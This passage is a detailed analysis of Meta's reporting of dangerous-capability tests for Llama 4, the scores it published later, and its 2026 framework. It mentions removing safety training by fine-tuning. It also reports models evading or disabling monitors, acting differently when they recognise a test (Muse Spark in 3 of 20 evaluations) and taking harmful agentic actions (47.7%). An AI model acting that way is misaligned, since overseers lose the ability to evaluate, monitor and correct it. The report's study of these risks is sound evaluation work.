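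The institute quoted Meta's list of the cyber skills Meta had tested and noted that the card gave no more details. It did not mention Meta's conclusion on cyber risk, which is the next sentence in the version of the card that Stanford CRFM quotes. The institute may have read a copy without that sentence. NVIDIA's copy, updated in July 2025, lacks it, and it isn't clear why.

In a second comparison later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked at elicitation, using a European Union code of practice that requires signatories to bring out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods. The institute wrote "Not Mentioned" for Llama 4, as it did for models from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI had reported up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and Meta could have reported the number of attempts for Llama 4 in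 one line.

### Stanford's scores

Stanford CRFM scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, giving one point for each question a company answered well enough. Two team members scored every answer separately and then settled their differences. According to Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the two scorers initially agreed on 89.4% of answers, and each company then had a chance to respond.

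| Question about Llama 4 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did Meta list the risks it considered? | 1 | It listed them in the card |
| Did it publish risk results at release? | 0 | It described how it assesses remaining risk, without results |
| Did it publish code and prompts for repeating the risk tests? | 0 | No disclosure |
| Did it name outside evaluators who tested the model before release? | 0 | No disclosure |
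| Did it give figures on the people it hired to evaluate risks? | 0 | No disclosure |
| Did it publish risk thresholds? | 1 | It had published the Frontier AI Framework |

Meta also scored zero on all five questions about mitigations, which cover safety training and protection against theft of the weights. Many other companies received some of the same zeros. Only IBM published everything needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its tests of mitigations. Only four of the 13 companies published risk results at release.

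Meta scored zero on both points for outside evaluation because it did not say whether anyone outside the company had tested the model. Stanford CRFM would have given Meta the point for naming outside evaluators if Meta had said there were none, and the point on hired evaluators if Meta had said it had no such contracts. The scores are therefore not evidence that nobody outside Meta tested the model.

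Meta's total fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, to about half its 2024 level. Of the six companies the index has covered in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. The team also made several of the older questions stricter.

The index measures a company's general openness better than its reporting of dangerous capabilities. Google, Meta and DeepSeek each scored 20% on the five risk questions, yet the Future of Life Institute counted eight pages of frontier risk tests for Google's model, one for Meta's and none for DeepSeek's. To earn the point for risk results, a company must publish figures at release for most of the risks it lists. Stanford CRFM's example of a good answer gives success rates for attempts to get harmful replies from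 a model. A company could therefore earn the point with refusal scores and no test of capability.

### The LMArena dispute

A dispute over marketing gave outsiders another reason to want evidence they could check. Meta advertised Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out in *Llama 4: Did Meta just push the panic button?* that the score belonged to an unreleased "experimental chat version", and called this "sneaky". Meta's announcement had labelled the model an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference.

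The dispute was about which version of the model had earned a score, and Meta doesn't say which version it used in its weapons and cyber tests either. The dispute itself is not evidence about weapons or hacking.

### Released weights let others test

Meta set out the general case for its approach in the framework, two months before it released Llama 4. One argument is that publishing weights allows "the broader community to independently assess the capabilities of our models". Meta repeats part of this case in the model card, where it encourages people to use Llama for research and for tools that address new risks.

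Open weights are an advantage for outside testing. Researchers who study a closed model depend on the access its developer allows, and the developer can change the model while they work. Anyone with the Llama 4 weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals and run it thousands of times. Outside researchers also have no launch date to meet, while Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test under significant time pressure. In this respect, Llama 4 is easier to check than OpenAI's o3, even though OpenAI published far more about o3.

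However, the weights contain no record of Meta's test results or how it judged them. Suppose an outside group finds that Llama 4 solves 30 of 40 hacking challenges. Meta may have seen a similar result and judged it acceptable, or it may have seen a much lower one because its test set-up was weak. The group can't determine which happened from access to the model, and the difference is important to anyone deciding whether to trust Meta's next release.

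Some tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat. Anyone with a suitable machine and some skill can run a public set of hacking puzzles, but few groups will run a biological uplift study on a model that is already public.

Meta used a version of this argument with Stanford CRFM. When asked how much computing power and time Llama 4 needs for a specified task, Meta answered that "any developer can benchmark inference" because the weights are available. Stanford CRFM's index gave Meta no point for this answer because the question was about what Meta had disclosed. Meta did earn points for releasing its weights and for code that shows how the model works, since these answered the questions asked.

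Companies that release model weights openly can still report their tests. IBM releases the weights of its Granite models and scored 100% on the risk questions. Granite is a different case, because IBM does not intend it to be a frontier model and may have fewer dangerous results to worry about. But AI21 Labs, another open-weight developer, also published risk results at release.

### Some details are sensitive

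In the framework, Meta withholds the full details of its threat scenarios because it wants to "better understand how to balance transparency and security". This reason does not cover scores, the number of tests or the names of the comparison models, and Meta does not cite security in the model card as its reason for omitting them.

The first two arguments are also in tension. If Meta expects the public to measure Llama 4's abilities, attackers can measure them too. A published score might still save an attacker some time by showing what the model is good at, but the attacker could learn much more by downloading the model and using it.

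Reed and colleagues describe ways to publish more without revealing dangerous information. A developer can publish one example question with the sensitive words blacked out, as OpenAI has done. Developers also worry that future models will learn the answers to published questions, which would spoil the test, but a single example does little damage. If even a redacted example is too risky to publish, an outside body can review the material and vouch for it.

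The table shows whether Meta could have published each missing fact and whether others can now work it out. The middle column is a judgement, and the details would depend on the test.

| Missing fact | Could Meta have published it safely? | Can outsiders recover it from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version it tested | Yes | No, though they can test every released version |
| Number and type of tests | Yes | No |
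| Scores on any public tests | Yes | Yes, approximately, by running the tests |
| Overall scores on private tests | Probably | No, though they can run similar tests |
| Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Yes, at least in outline | No, though they can try their own |
| Names and scores of peer models | Yes | No, though they can choose their own comparisons |
| An example question | Usually, with parts blacked out | No |
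| Full weapons questions and attack scenarios | No | No |
| Names of any outside testers | Yes, if their contracts allowed it | No |
| Risk level, and the reasons for it | Yes, without the sensitive evidence | No |

Only one of the ten rows would clearly have been dangerous to publish. Most of the others are facts about Meta's own conduct, which releasing the weights does not reveal.

### Evaluation science is immature

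Meta calls AI model evaluation "a nascent science" in the framework. It uses this to explain why it sets no fixed numerical cut-offs and has no standard list of tests.

The same point could be an argument for publishing less. A low score may falsely reassure people, as Meta's own hacking puzzles showed, and a high score on multiple-choice questions may alarm them about a model that would be of little use in a laboratory. A company might reasonably decide that publishing a score with little meaning is worse than publishing none.

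But a company can publish a score and explain its limits, as Meta did for much of its cyber work on Llama 3. Reed and colleagues argue that because the field is immature, more experts should see the details, since they may find mistakes that the developer missed. Meta makes nearly the same point in the framework when it predicts that open releases will "improve the state of the art in risk evaluation".

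Immature tests also make Meta's conclusion on cyber risk harder to accept without evidence. If experts have to judge what risk level a score implies, readers need to know what the experts saw and how they reasoned. Meta has since moved toward disclosing more, saying in its 2026 framework that it will "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that commercial interests explain the general pattern. Publishing results on what their models do well, as 12 of the 13 companies did, helps to sell the models, while publishing results on risk could expose a company to lawsuits. There is no direct evidence that these interests influenced Meta's decision on Llama 4.

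### Meta's answers to Stanford

These arguments predate the criticism, but Meta responded directly to one assessor. Stanford CRFM sent companies their first scores in August and September 2025 and invited corrections. Meta's report marks two answers about mitigations as updated. The updates describe Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's filter, and list the hazards it detects, including indiscriminate weapons.

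The team still gave no credit, because the questions were about changes to the model during training and Llama Guard is a separate program. The distinction matters for open weights because users can run the model without Llama Guard. Meta's final answer on risk evaluation still described its general process and gave no results.

### How much the scores would have settled

Stein-Perlman mainly criticised the companies that had published the most. OpenAI, for example, argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyber risk, but did not say what the threshold was or how it would recognise a truly dangerous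 model.

Reed and colleagues found a similar gap in the chemical and biological sections of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three specified concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. A defender of Meta could fairly argue that a few pages of scores would have made the Llama 4 card look more rigorous without showing that the models were safe.

However, others could find the weakness in those reports because the companies had published enough detail. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on a set of AI research tasks and the older 3.6 Sonnet scored 21%. Because Anthropic published these scores and not only a conclusion, Stein-Perlman could compare them with the 51% that METR had already got from the older model. Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure made the scores not directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests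 that its testers had not brought out the model's full ability.

Nobody could do the same for Llama 4 in April 2025. Reed and colleagues chose the three reports partly for their detail and noted that some other companies had published too little about their tests for a useful comparison. That description fits Meta's model card, although they don't name the company.

Scores would therefore have been most useful alongside an explanation. Stein-Perlman asks companies to report their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds, and thinks this "should be easy". Meta could have explained its interpretation and what would change its mind without publishing any scores. For instance, it could have said that it would have withheld Llama 4 if the model had completed a break-in on a test network, and that the model had not done so.

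Stein-Perlman also expects the test results to have little effect on how companies train, protect and release their models. If that is right, better reporting would not have made Meta more cautious about Llama 4. It might still have helped governments and other outsiders, who had no other way of knowing what Meta had found before it released the weights.

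## The Llama 4 test scores Meta published in September 2025

Meta first published dangerous capability scores for Llama 4 on 24 September 2025, in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which explained why Meta was releasing the weights of Code World Model, its coding model. (A preprint copy is dated 11 May 2026.) Meta argued that the new model was no more dangerous than models people could already download, and it tested three of these for comparison. One was Llama 4 Maverick, and the report gives its scores in hacking, chemistry and biology, which the April model card had left out.

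The other two were Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Meta draws conclusions only about Code World Model and gives Maverick no risk level.

### How Meta ran the tests

Meta tried harder to elicit the models' full abilities than it had with its hacking puzzles in 2024. It used the settings each developer recommended, let every model write up to 65,536 tokens, and ran ordinary benchmarks to check that the three comparison models weren't performing worse in its test environment.

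In the hacking exercises, models could use a Bash command line and Python. Each model had ten attempts at an exercise, each limited to 15 minutes, and Meta counted the exercise as solved if any attempt worked. Meta chose this limit because it had found that successful attempts usually finished well before then.

For most of the question-based tests, Meta reports an average score with a 95% confidence interval. It calculated the chemical and biological intervals by drawing questions and answers at random from the results, averaging the scores, and repeating this 1,000 times. These intervals therefore reflect both the limited number of questions and the variation in a model's answers.

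The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists a refusal rate of 0.0% for Maverick on all 13 question sets for which Meta counted refusals, so refusals do not explain its scores on these questions. Maverick sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta had another language model extract them before scoring.

The refusal count doesn't cover the hacking exercises. In those exercises, Meta saw some responses that described an attack in general terms without carrying it out, and thought safety training might be the cause. Meta gives gpt-oss-120b as an example but doesn't say how often Maverick responded this way.

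Meta also tried six system prompts on Code World Model but reports no such search for Maverick, which ran without a system prompt. This probably made little difference, since the best and worst prompts differed by at most about five percentage points. If it had any effect, it made the comparison slightly stricter for Code World Model.

### Hacking scores

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model |
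|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber, security knowledge | 70.5% ± 2.0 | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 61.4% ± 2.1 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |
| Cybench, challenges solved | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Hack The Box, machines taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| Native code exploitation, tasks solved | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

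Maverick had the highest score on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous knowledge, but solved the fewest challenges on Cybench, a public set of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises.

Maverick solved seven Cybench challenges, most of them easy. Meta's percentages imply that it solved six of the 14 easy challenges, none of the 18 medium ones and one of the eight hard ones. Cybench's difficulty levels are based on how quickly people solved each challenge in competition, which doesn't always reflect how hard it is for a model.

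Hack The Box is a training platform on which people practise breaking into virtual machines. Maverick completed 54.2% of the steps on average, with a lot of help from Meta. Meta told the models what kinds of flaws were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result and let it go on to the next. The score therefore measures how many separate steps Maverick could complete with hints, not how far it could get into a machine alone. Without help, it would probably have got less far.

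Meta's native code exploitation tasks are private. Most require a model to find a flaw in a program and use it to run code on a remote machine. None of the four models solved anything beyond the easy tasks. Meta reports that the models guessed too much, used debugging tools too little and struggled to keep track of several steps.

These tests are small, and Meta gives no confidence intervals for the exercises. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives 95% intervals of about 9% to 32% for Maverick's 7 out of 40 and about 16% to 43% for gpt-oss-120b's 11 out of 40, so the two overlap heavily. A model that solves a quarter of such challenges on average would solve seven or fewer out of 40 about 18% of the time. All four models tried the same challenges, so comparing them challenge by challenge would be more precise, but that requires more than the totals.

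The other exercises provide even weaker evidence of how the models compare. By the same method, a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, and 1 out of 12 with a rate from about 1% to 35%.

The scores fit Meta's statement in April that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a cyber catastrophe. Maverick couldn't take over any of ten practice machines, even with hints, so it was unlikely to break into a well-defended company by itself. The scores are weaker evidence of whether Maverick gave human hackers significant uplift, the framework's test for high risk, because nobody hacked with its help in these tests.

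### Chemical and biological scores

WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem test knowledge that has peaceful and harmful uses. Three tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio measure practical knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology, virology and work with human pathogens. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail.

Meta developed two private tests, the BioKnowledge Proxy and the BioProtocol Proxy, with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. The test questions cover less dangerous stand-ins for the organisms and toxins that concern Meta, so a model can show relevant skill without revealing how to work with the dangerous ones.

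| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 78.1% ± 2.3 | Not given |
| WMDP-Chem | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | Not given |
| Molecular biology (SecureBio) | 41.8% ± 6.7 | 38.5% ± 6.8 | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 32.7% ± 5.8 | 33.0% |
| Virology (SecureBio) | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 22.0% |
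| Human pathogens (SecureBio) | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 33.2% ± 8.7 | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 31.2% ± 7.8 | 31.0% |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | 71.8% ± 6.0 | 71.1% ± 6.2 | 76.5% ± 5.3 | 69.5% ± 5.5 | Not given |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | 40.7% ± 8.8 | 35.2% ± 8.8 | 42.2% ± 8.8 | 28.7% ± 7.5 | Not given |
| BioLP-Bench | 15.9% ± 2.6 | 12.5% ± 2.3 | 25.0% ± 3.1 | 17.7% ± 2.7 | Not given |
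| BioProtocol Proxy | 46.0% ± 4.8 | 51.0% ± 4.7 | 50.3% ± 4.8 | 43.6% ± 4.7 | Not given |

Maverick scored higher than the human experts on all three SecureBio tests, but it was clearly ahead only in molecular biology, where its interval was 35.1% to 48.5% and the expert score was 33.0%. Its intervals on the other two tests include the expert scores. The molecular biology comparison was fairly demanding because the expert score is the median for biologists who answered questions in their own field.

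These scores are the most important new information about Llama 4 in the report. In April, Meta had not stated a conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. The scores show that Maverick could answer difficult troubleshooting questions about as well as specialists, and perhaps better. That doesn't show that it would help an amateur make a weapon, since Hong and colleagues' laboratory experiment was inconclusive even with stronger models.

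Meta doesn't say what score on any of these tests would have worried it, but its later *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a rough idea. The report lists troubleshooting scores "substantially above human expert baselines" among the reasons for rating Muse Spark high risk before safeguards. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the virology test, while Maverick scored 27.3%, only about five points above the experts.

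The evidence on chemistry is much more limited. WMDP-Chem, the only chemistry-specific test in the table, consists of 408 multiple-choice questions about concepts. Meta's claim to have assessed "Chemical & Biological" risk is based mostly on biology tests.

Meta also used tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, but showed the results only in a chart. All four models did worse than human experts, except on questions about scientific papers when the models could search the papers.

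Meta published a second set of Maverick scores in the Muse Spark report in April 2026:

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| WMDP-Chem | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Molecular biology (SecureBio) | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| Virology (SecureBio) | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| Human pathogens (SecureBio) | 39.4% | 44.9% |
| LAB-Bench, correcting protocols | Chart only | 64.7% |
| LAB-Bench, analysing DNA sequences with tools | Chart only | 75.5% |

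The five scores that appear in both reports agree within the margins of error. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) repeats three of them, carried over from April rather than measured a third time.

The April 2026 report also gives Maverick's results on five computational biology tasks, in which a model works with specialist software. Maverick scored zero on three of them, and 31.2 and 57.1 out of 100 on the other two. It seems to have been much better at answering biology questions than at these tasks.

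### Gaps in the tests

These scores come from a comparison Meta ran for a different release, with settings it chose for that purpose. They are not the missing results from April, and Meta doesn't say whether it had used any of the same tests on Llama 4 before releasing it. Maverick may have scored higher or lower in April if Meta used other tools or prompts. The comparison doesn't include Scout.

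Maverick's similarity to Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b also doesn't show that it added little risk when Meta released it, because both models came out after Llama 4. Judging Meta's decision to release it would require scores for the open-weight models available in early April 2025.

Meta left out tasks with images and tasks with inputs too long for Code World Model. This was reasonable for a report on Code World Model, but Maverick can read images, and a struggling amateur might show it a photograph of a failed experiment. The virology test includes images by design, but Meta used only its 101 text questions.

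The hacking exercises were narrow too. Meta warns that the models had only two basic tools, so the results may understate what a model could do with better ones. It also says it didn't test any model against a realistic company network with defenders, although a break-in at a well-defended company is the first cyber outcome in the framework.

Meta also ran one behavioural test, which measures whether a model contradicts what it knows when a user's request pressures it to. Maverick answered honestly or avoided answering in 49.8% of the cases where Meta could tell what it knew, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. This result is some evidence of how reliable Maverick is, but almost none of whether it could help with an attack.

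The most serious gap is that Meta did no harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model further to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* explains that Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

Stein-Perlman called this assumption totally wrong for an open-weight model. One expert can retrain the model and publish the new weights, which anyone can then use without knowing how to train a model. Meta's reference list includes a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes.

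Stein-Perlman was less sure how much the omission affected the results. Models generally don't refuse tests like these, so removing refusals might change little, and Maverick's refusal rate of 0.0% supports this for the written questions. This reasoning doesn't apply to training a model to be more dangerous. People could also train the open-weight models that already existed in this way, but that supports Meta's argument only if Code World Model wouldn't gain more from such training than they would.

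OpenAI had recently tested this on its gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). It trained the models on material chosen to maximise their dangerous abilities and gave them tools such as web browsing. The retrained models still scored lower overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on OpenAI's internal tests. Meta said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations of open-weight models.

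### The baseline argument

Meta rated Code World Model as moderate risk because it scored about the same as or lower than the three comparison models. Meta didn't try to show that the model was harmless.

Stein-Perlman thought this was the best evaluation report Meta had published, and credited Meta with doing more than it had for Llama 4. But Stein-Perlman also thought the tests were mediocre and that Meta was still doing worse than other companies. Weak tests might matter less here, though, because Meta was only trying to show that its model was weaker than others.

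There are good reasons to argue this way. Released models are the baseline because someone planning an attack can already download gpt-oss-120b, whatever Meta decides about its own model. A comparison also avoids having to say what score on a biology test is dangerous, which nobody knows. All three comparison models have open weights, which makes them more relevant than closed models would have been.

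However, tests that are too hard can hide differences between models. No model took over a Hack The Box machine, and none solved more than two of the 12 exploitation tasks. A considerably better model could have got the same score if it still couldn't finish the tasks, as the re-test of Meta's hacking puzzles had shown can happen. The written tests separate the models better, so the argument is stronger for biology than for hacking.

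The argument is also incomplete where it relies on Llama 4. Meta included Maverick in the baseline because it was already available, but Meta itself had made it available without publishing its test results or risk level. If Maverick had been high risk in April 2025, Code World Model would still have passed the comparison.

This doesn't matter much for Code World Model, because Meta could have reached the same conclusion without Maverick. On every test for which Meta published figures, Code World Model scored no higher than the better of Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

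Code World Model's moderate rating can't be applied to Llama 4, because Maverick did better on most of the tests, sometimes by a clear margin, as on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem.

### Rising baselines

The problem of rising baselines comes from models that score slightly above the best one already available. Code World Model scored below that model, so it contributed little to the problem.

The gpt-oss models are a possible example. OpenAI found that its retrained versions matched or marginally beat the best existing open-weight models on biological tests. It wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the web page for the same study, that these results contributed to its decision to release the models. The following month, Meta included gpt-oss-120b in its baseline, and it scored highest of the four models on all three SecureBio tests.

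Open-weight models had improved again by August 2026, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, shows that Meta again compared its model with other open-weight ones. Muse Glimmer scored 52.3% on the human pathogens test, higher than any of the four models in the 2025 report, although its lead over gpt-oss-120b's 48.1% is small enough to be due to chance. It scored well below Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from China, which scored 59.6%. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to materially enable new threats.

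That conclusion may be correct, since Kimi K3 was already available. But a company that looks only at the difference its own model makes may never find a reason to stop, even when the models already available are dangerous.

Meta's own tests suggest that this point may not be far off. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests on 16 tasks meant to capture the main obstacles to making and using biological weapons. On 8 of the tasks, Muse Spark reached the level at which Meta thinks a model might help an attacker. An unnamed open-weight model reached it on 9. Muse Spark would have added little compared with that model, but Meta still rated it high risk before safeguards, partly because of these tasks. In this case, Meta considered what the model could do and not only what it added.

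A developer could compare its model with the latest models to see what a release adds, and with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses, to see how much more dangerous the available models have become.

### Outside tests and later models

Comparable chemical, biological or cyber scores from outside Meta are hard to find for Llama 4. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one of the broader independent assessments, covering hacking, biology, chemistry and other risks. The lab's testing continued until July 2025 and covered 18 models, including four Llama 3 models but not Llama 4. Meta argues that open weights let the community assess its models, which is true in principle but depends on someone outside Meta running the tests.

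Maverick's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the model 160th of 248 for general ability, down from 15th of 101 at its release (*Llama 4 Maverick*). The table compares its 2025 scores with those of three models from 2026. The Muse Spark 1.1 figures come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | Muse Glimmer (open weights) | Kimi K3 (open weights) | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) |
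|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (SecureBio) | 27.3% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Human pathogens (SecureBio) | 39.4% | 52.3% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| Molecular biology (SecureBio) | 41.8% | 41.5% | 58.9% | 53.2% |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Cybench | 17.5% in ten attempts | Not given | Not given | 92.9% in one attempt |

Scores on WMDP-Bio have hardly changed, because models were already scoring close to the maximum in 2025. Scores on the other tests have risen a lot, including for models that anyone can download. Muse Glimmer has less than a tenth of Maverick's parameters, yet it matches Maverick in molecular biology and does better in virology.

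The change in hacking is even greater. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved every Cybench challenge, according to the same report. Part of the improvement comes from better test conditions. For the original Muse Spark, Meta allowed up to 24 hours for each attempt instead of 15 minutes. The model kept solving more challenges over several hours, and it solved 79.0% within ten attempts. Extra time alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that score and Maverick's 17.5%, since Meta found in 2025 that the models it tested then gained almost nothing after the first 15 minutes.

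## How Meta's framework and reports changed in 2026

Meta replaced the Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework a year after releasing Llama 4, on 7 April 2026 according to its change log. The next day it launched Muse Spark, a model it kept on its own servers. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the launch a clean break from the Llama family. The new framework requires Meta to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release. The Muse Spark report gives the kind of scores and risk levels that the Llama 4 card lacks.

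### The new thresholds

| | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, or only those that "exceed" them | Models likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, models likely to equal one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
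| **Risk domains** | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| **Moderate** | No significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy |
| **High** | Significant uplift: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| **Critical** | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
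| **Who decides** | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| **Reporting** | Meta plans to keep sharing "relevant information" | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

A model "substantially contributes" if it is "a material factor in a given outcome". According to Meta's change log, this standard replaces "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. But the high level already depended on significant uplift, so the wording changed most at the critical level. It's hard to say whether "material factor" is a stricter test at the high level than "significant uplift", because Meta gives no general number for either.

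The new wording fixes a problem at the critical level. Under the old test, two equally dangerous models from rival companies could both fall short of the critical rating, but both could now count as material factors. The high and critical levels are also easier to tell apart, because critical risk now includes dangers that arise before full deployment, such as theft of the weights or misuse inside the company, while high risk is about deployment.

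The practical difference between the new actions and the old ones, "stop" and "do not release", is smaller than the much weaker wording suggests. Meta could already release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate, and could resume work on a critical-risk model once it had adequate mitigations. It now has to define, implement and validate safeguards before it proceeds. This route is of limited use for open-weight models, because Meta also has to consider attackers who retrain the model.

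Meta also widened its first cyber outcome. The 2025 version required an attack automated from start to finish against a company that followed best security practice. The new version covers a model that substantially lowers the barrier to an attack, or its cost, if the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The target need only have defences typical of its kind.

Meta still uses inconsistent baselines. It leaves out general-purpose AI when deciding whether an outcome is new, but still lets the control group use general-purpose AI in its uplift studies, so the baseline in those studies can keep rising as that AI improves.

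### Loss of control

The Center for AI Policy had criticised the 2025 framework for leaving out AI systems that escape human control. Meta now includes two such outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. The first could happen if AI speeds up research so much that testing can't keep pace, or if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second could happen if a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

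Meta begins with fairly simple checks. One is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task and still do both well. A model that passes any check gets harder and more realistic tests.

For models that pass, Meta also gives example limits on bad behaviour, such as a rate of at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when working as an agent. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta reports a rate of 47.7% for Muse Spark, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta adopted the limit one day before it launched Muse Spark, so it may already have known roughly how the model would score. Meta rated the model's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower.

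Meta also published an unfavourable finding from an outside tester. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had previously examined. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

### Numerical cut-offs

In 2025, Meta argued that evaluation science could not yet support definitive numbers. The new framework still has no general number for uplift, but it contains some cut-offs, the clearest of which is for hacking. Meta first tests a model on simple, self-contained challenges, which can include Cybench. If the model's chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower.

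A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high risk, and Meta won't deploy it as planned until it has run harder tests. Meta's example of a high-risk result on those tests is breaking through a corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software would also count.

The new framework also covers fine-tuning, which Meta left out of its tests of Code World Model. Meta says that if it is considering an open release, it will train the model further in the relevant domain to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.

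### The Llama 4 card under the new rules

The new framework is a useful standard for judging the Llama 4 card, though Meta can't have broken it with the card because it did not exist in April 2025. Llama 4 would probably have fallen within its scope. The framework covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in even one risk domain, and Maverick was well ahead of the largest Llama 3 model on hard science questions.

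| What a preparedness report must contain | What Meta gave in the Llama 4 card |
|---|---|
| A risk level, with reasons | None |
| Evaluation results for each risk domain | A general conclusion for cyber, without scores; nothing for chemical and biological risk |
| Methods, including elicitation, time and resources | A brief outline |
| Results for comparable models, and for human experts where available | A mention of unnamed peer models for cyber, without results |
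| Evidence that the safeguards are adequate | A description of the safeguards, without results |
| The access that outside evaluators had | Nothing |
| Known problems in applying the test results to real use | Nothing specific to the dangerous capability tests |
| Reasons for withholding information, as far as Meta can safely give them | None |

The card would therefore fail even if Meta had called it a preparedness report. Meta could easily have fixed some of these failures, such as the missing risk level, but others would have required tests that it may not have run.

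The scores Meta published later wouldn't fully settle Llama 4's risk level under the new rules either. Maverick solved 7 of 40 Cybench challenges (17.5%) in ten attempts, far below 75%, but the rule applies to each category, and some categories are tiny. Meta's Muse Spark report lists only two Cybench challenges in software exploitation, so solving both would give a model 100% in that category even if its total were very low. Maverick probably would have stayed below 75% in every category, but its total doesn't prove it. Meta also ran these tests without the extra training it now promises for open-weight models.

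Meta has no single passing score for biology, but it gives experts' performance as an example of a useful threshold. Maverick scored about as well as experts or better on three troubleshooting tests. Under the new framework, those scores would probably have been a reason to run more realistic tests.

### A chemical finding for Muse Spark

Meta tested Muse Spark on 15 tasks that would normally be obstacles to making a chemical weapon. It developed the tasks with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Eight tasks covered synthesis, five covered purification, and one each covered manufacture and formulation. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers averaged at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" at 70%.

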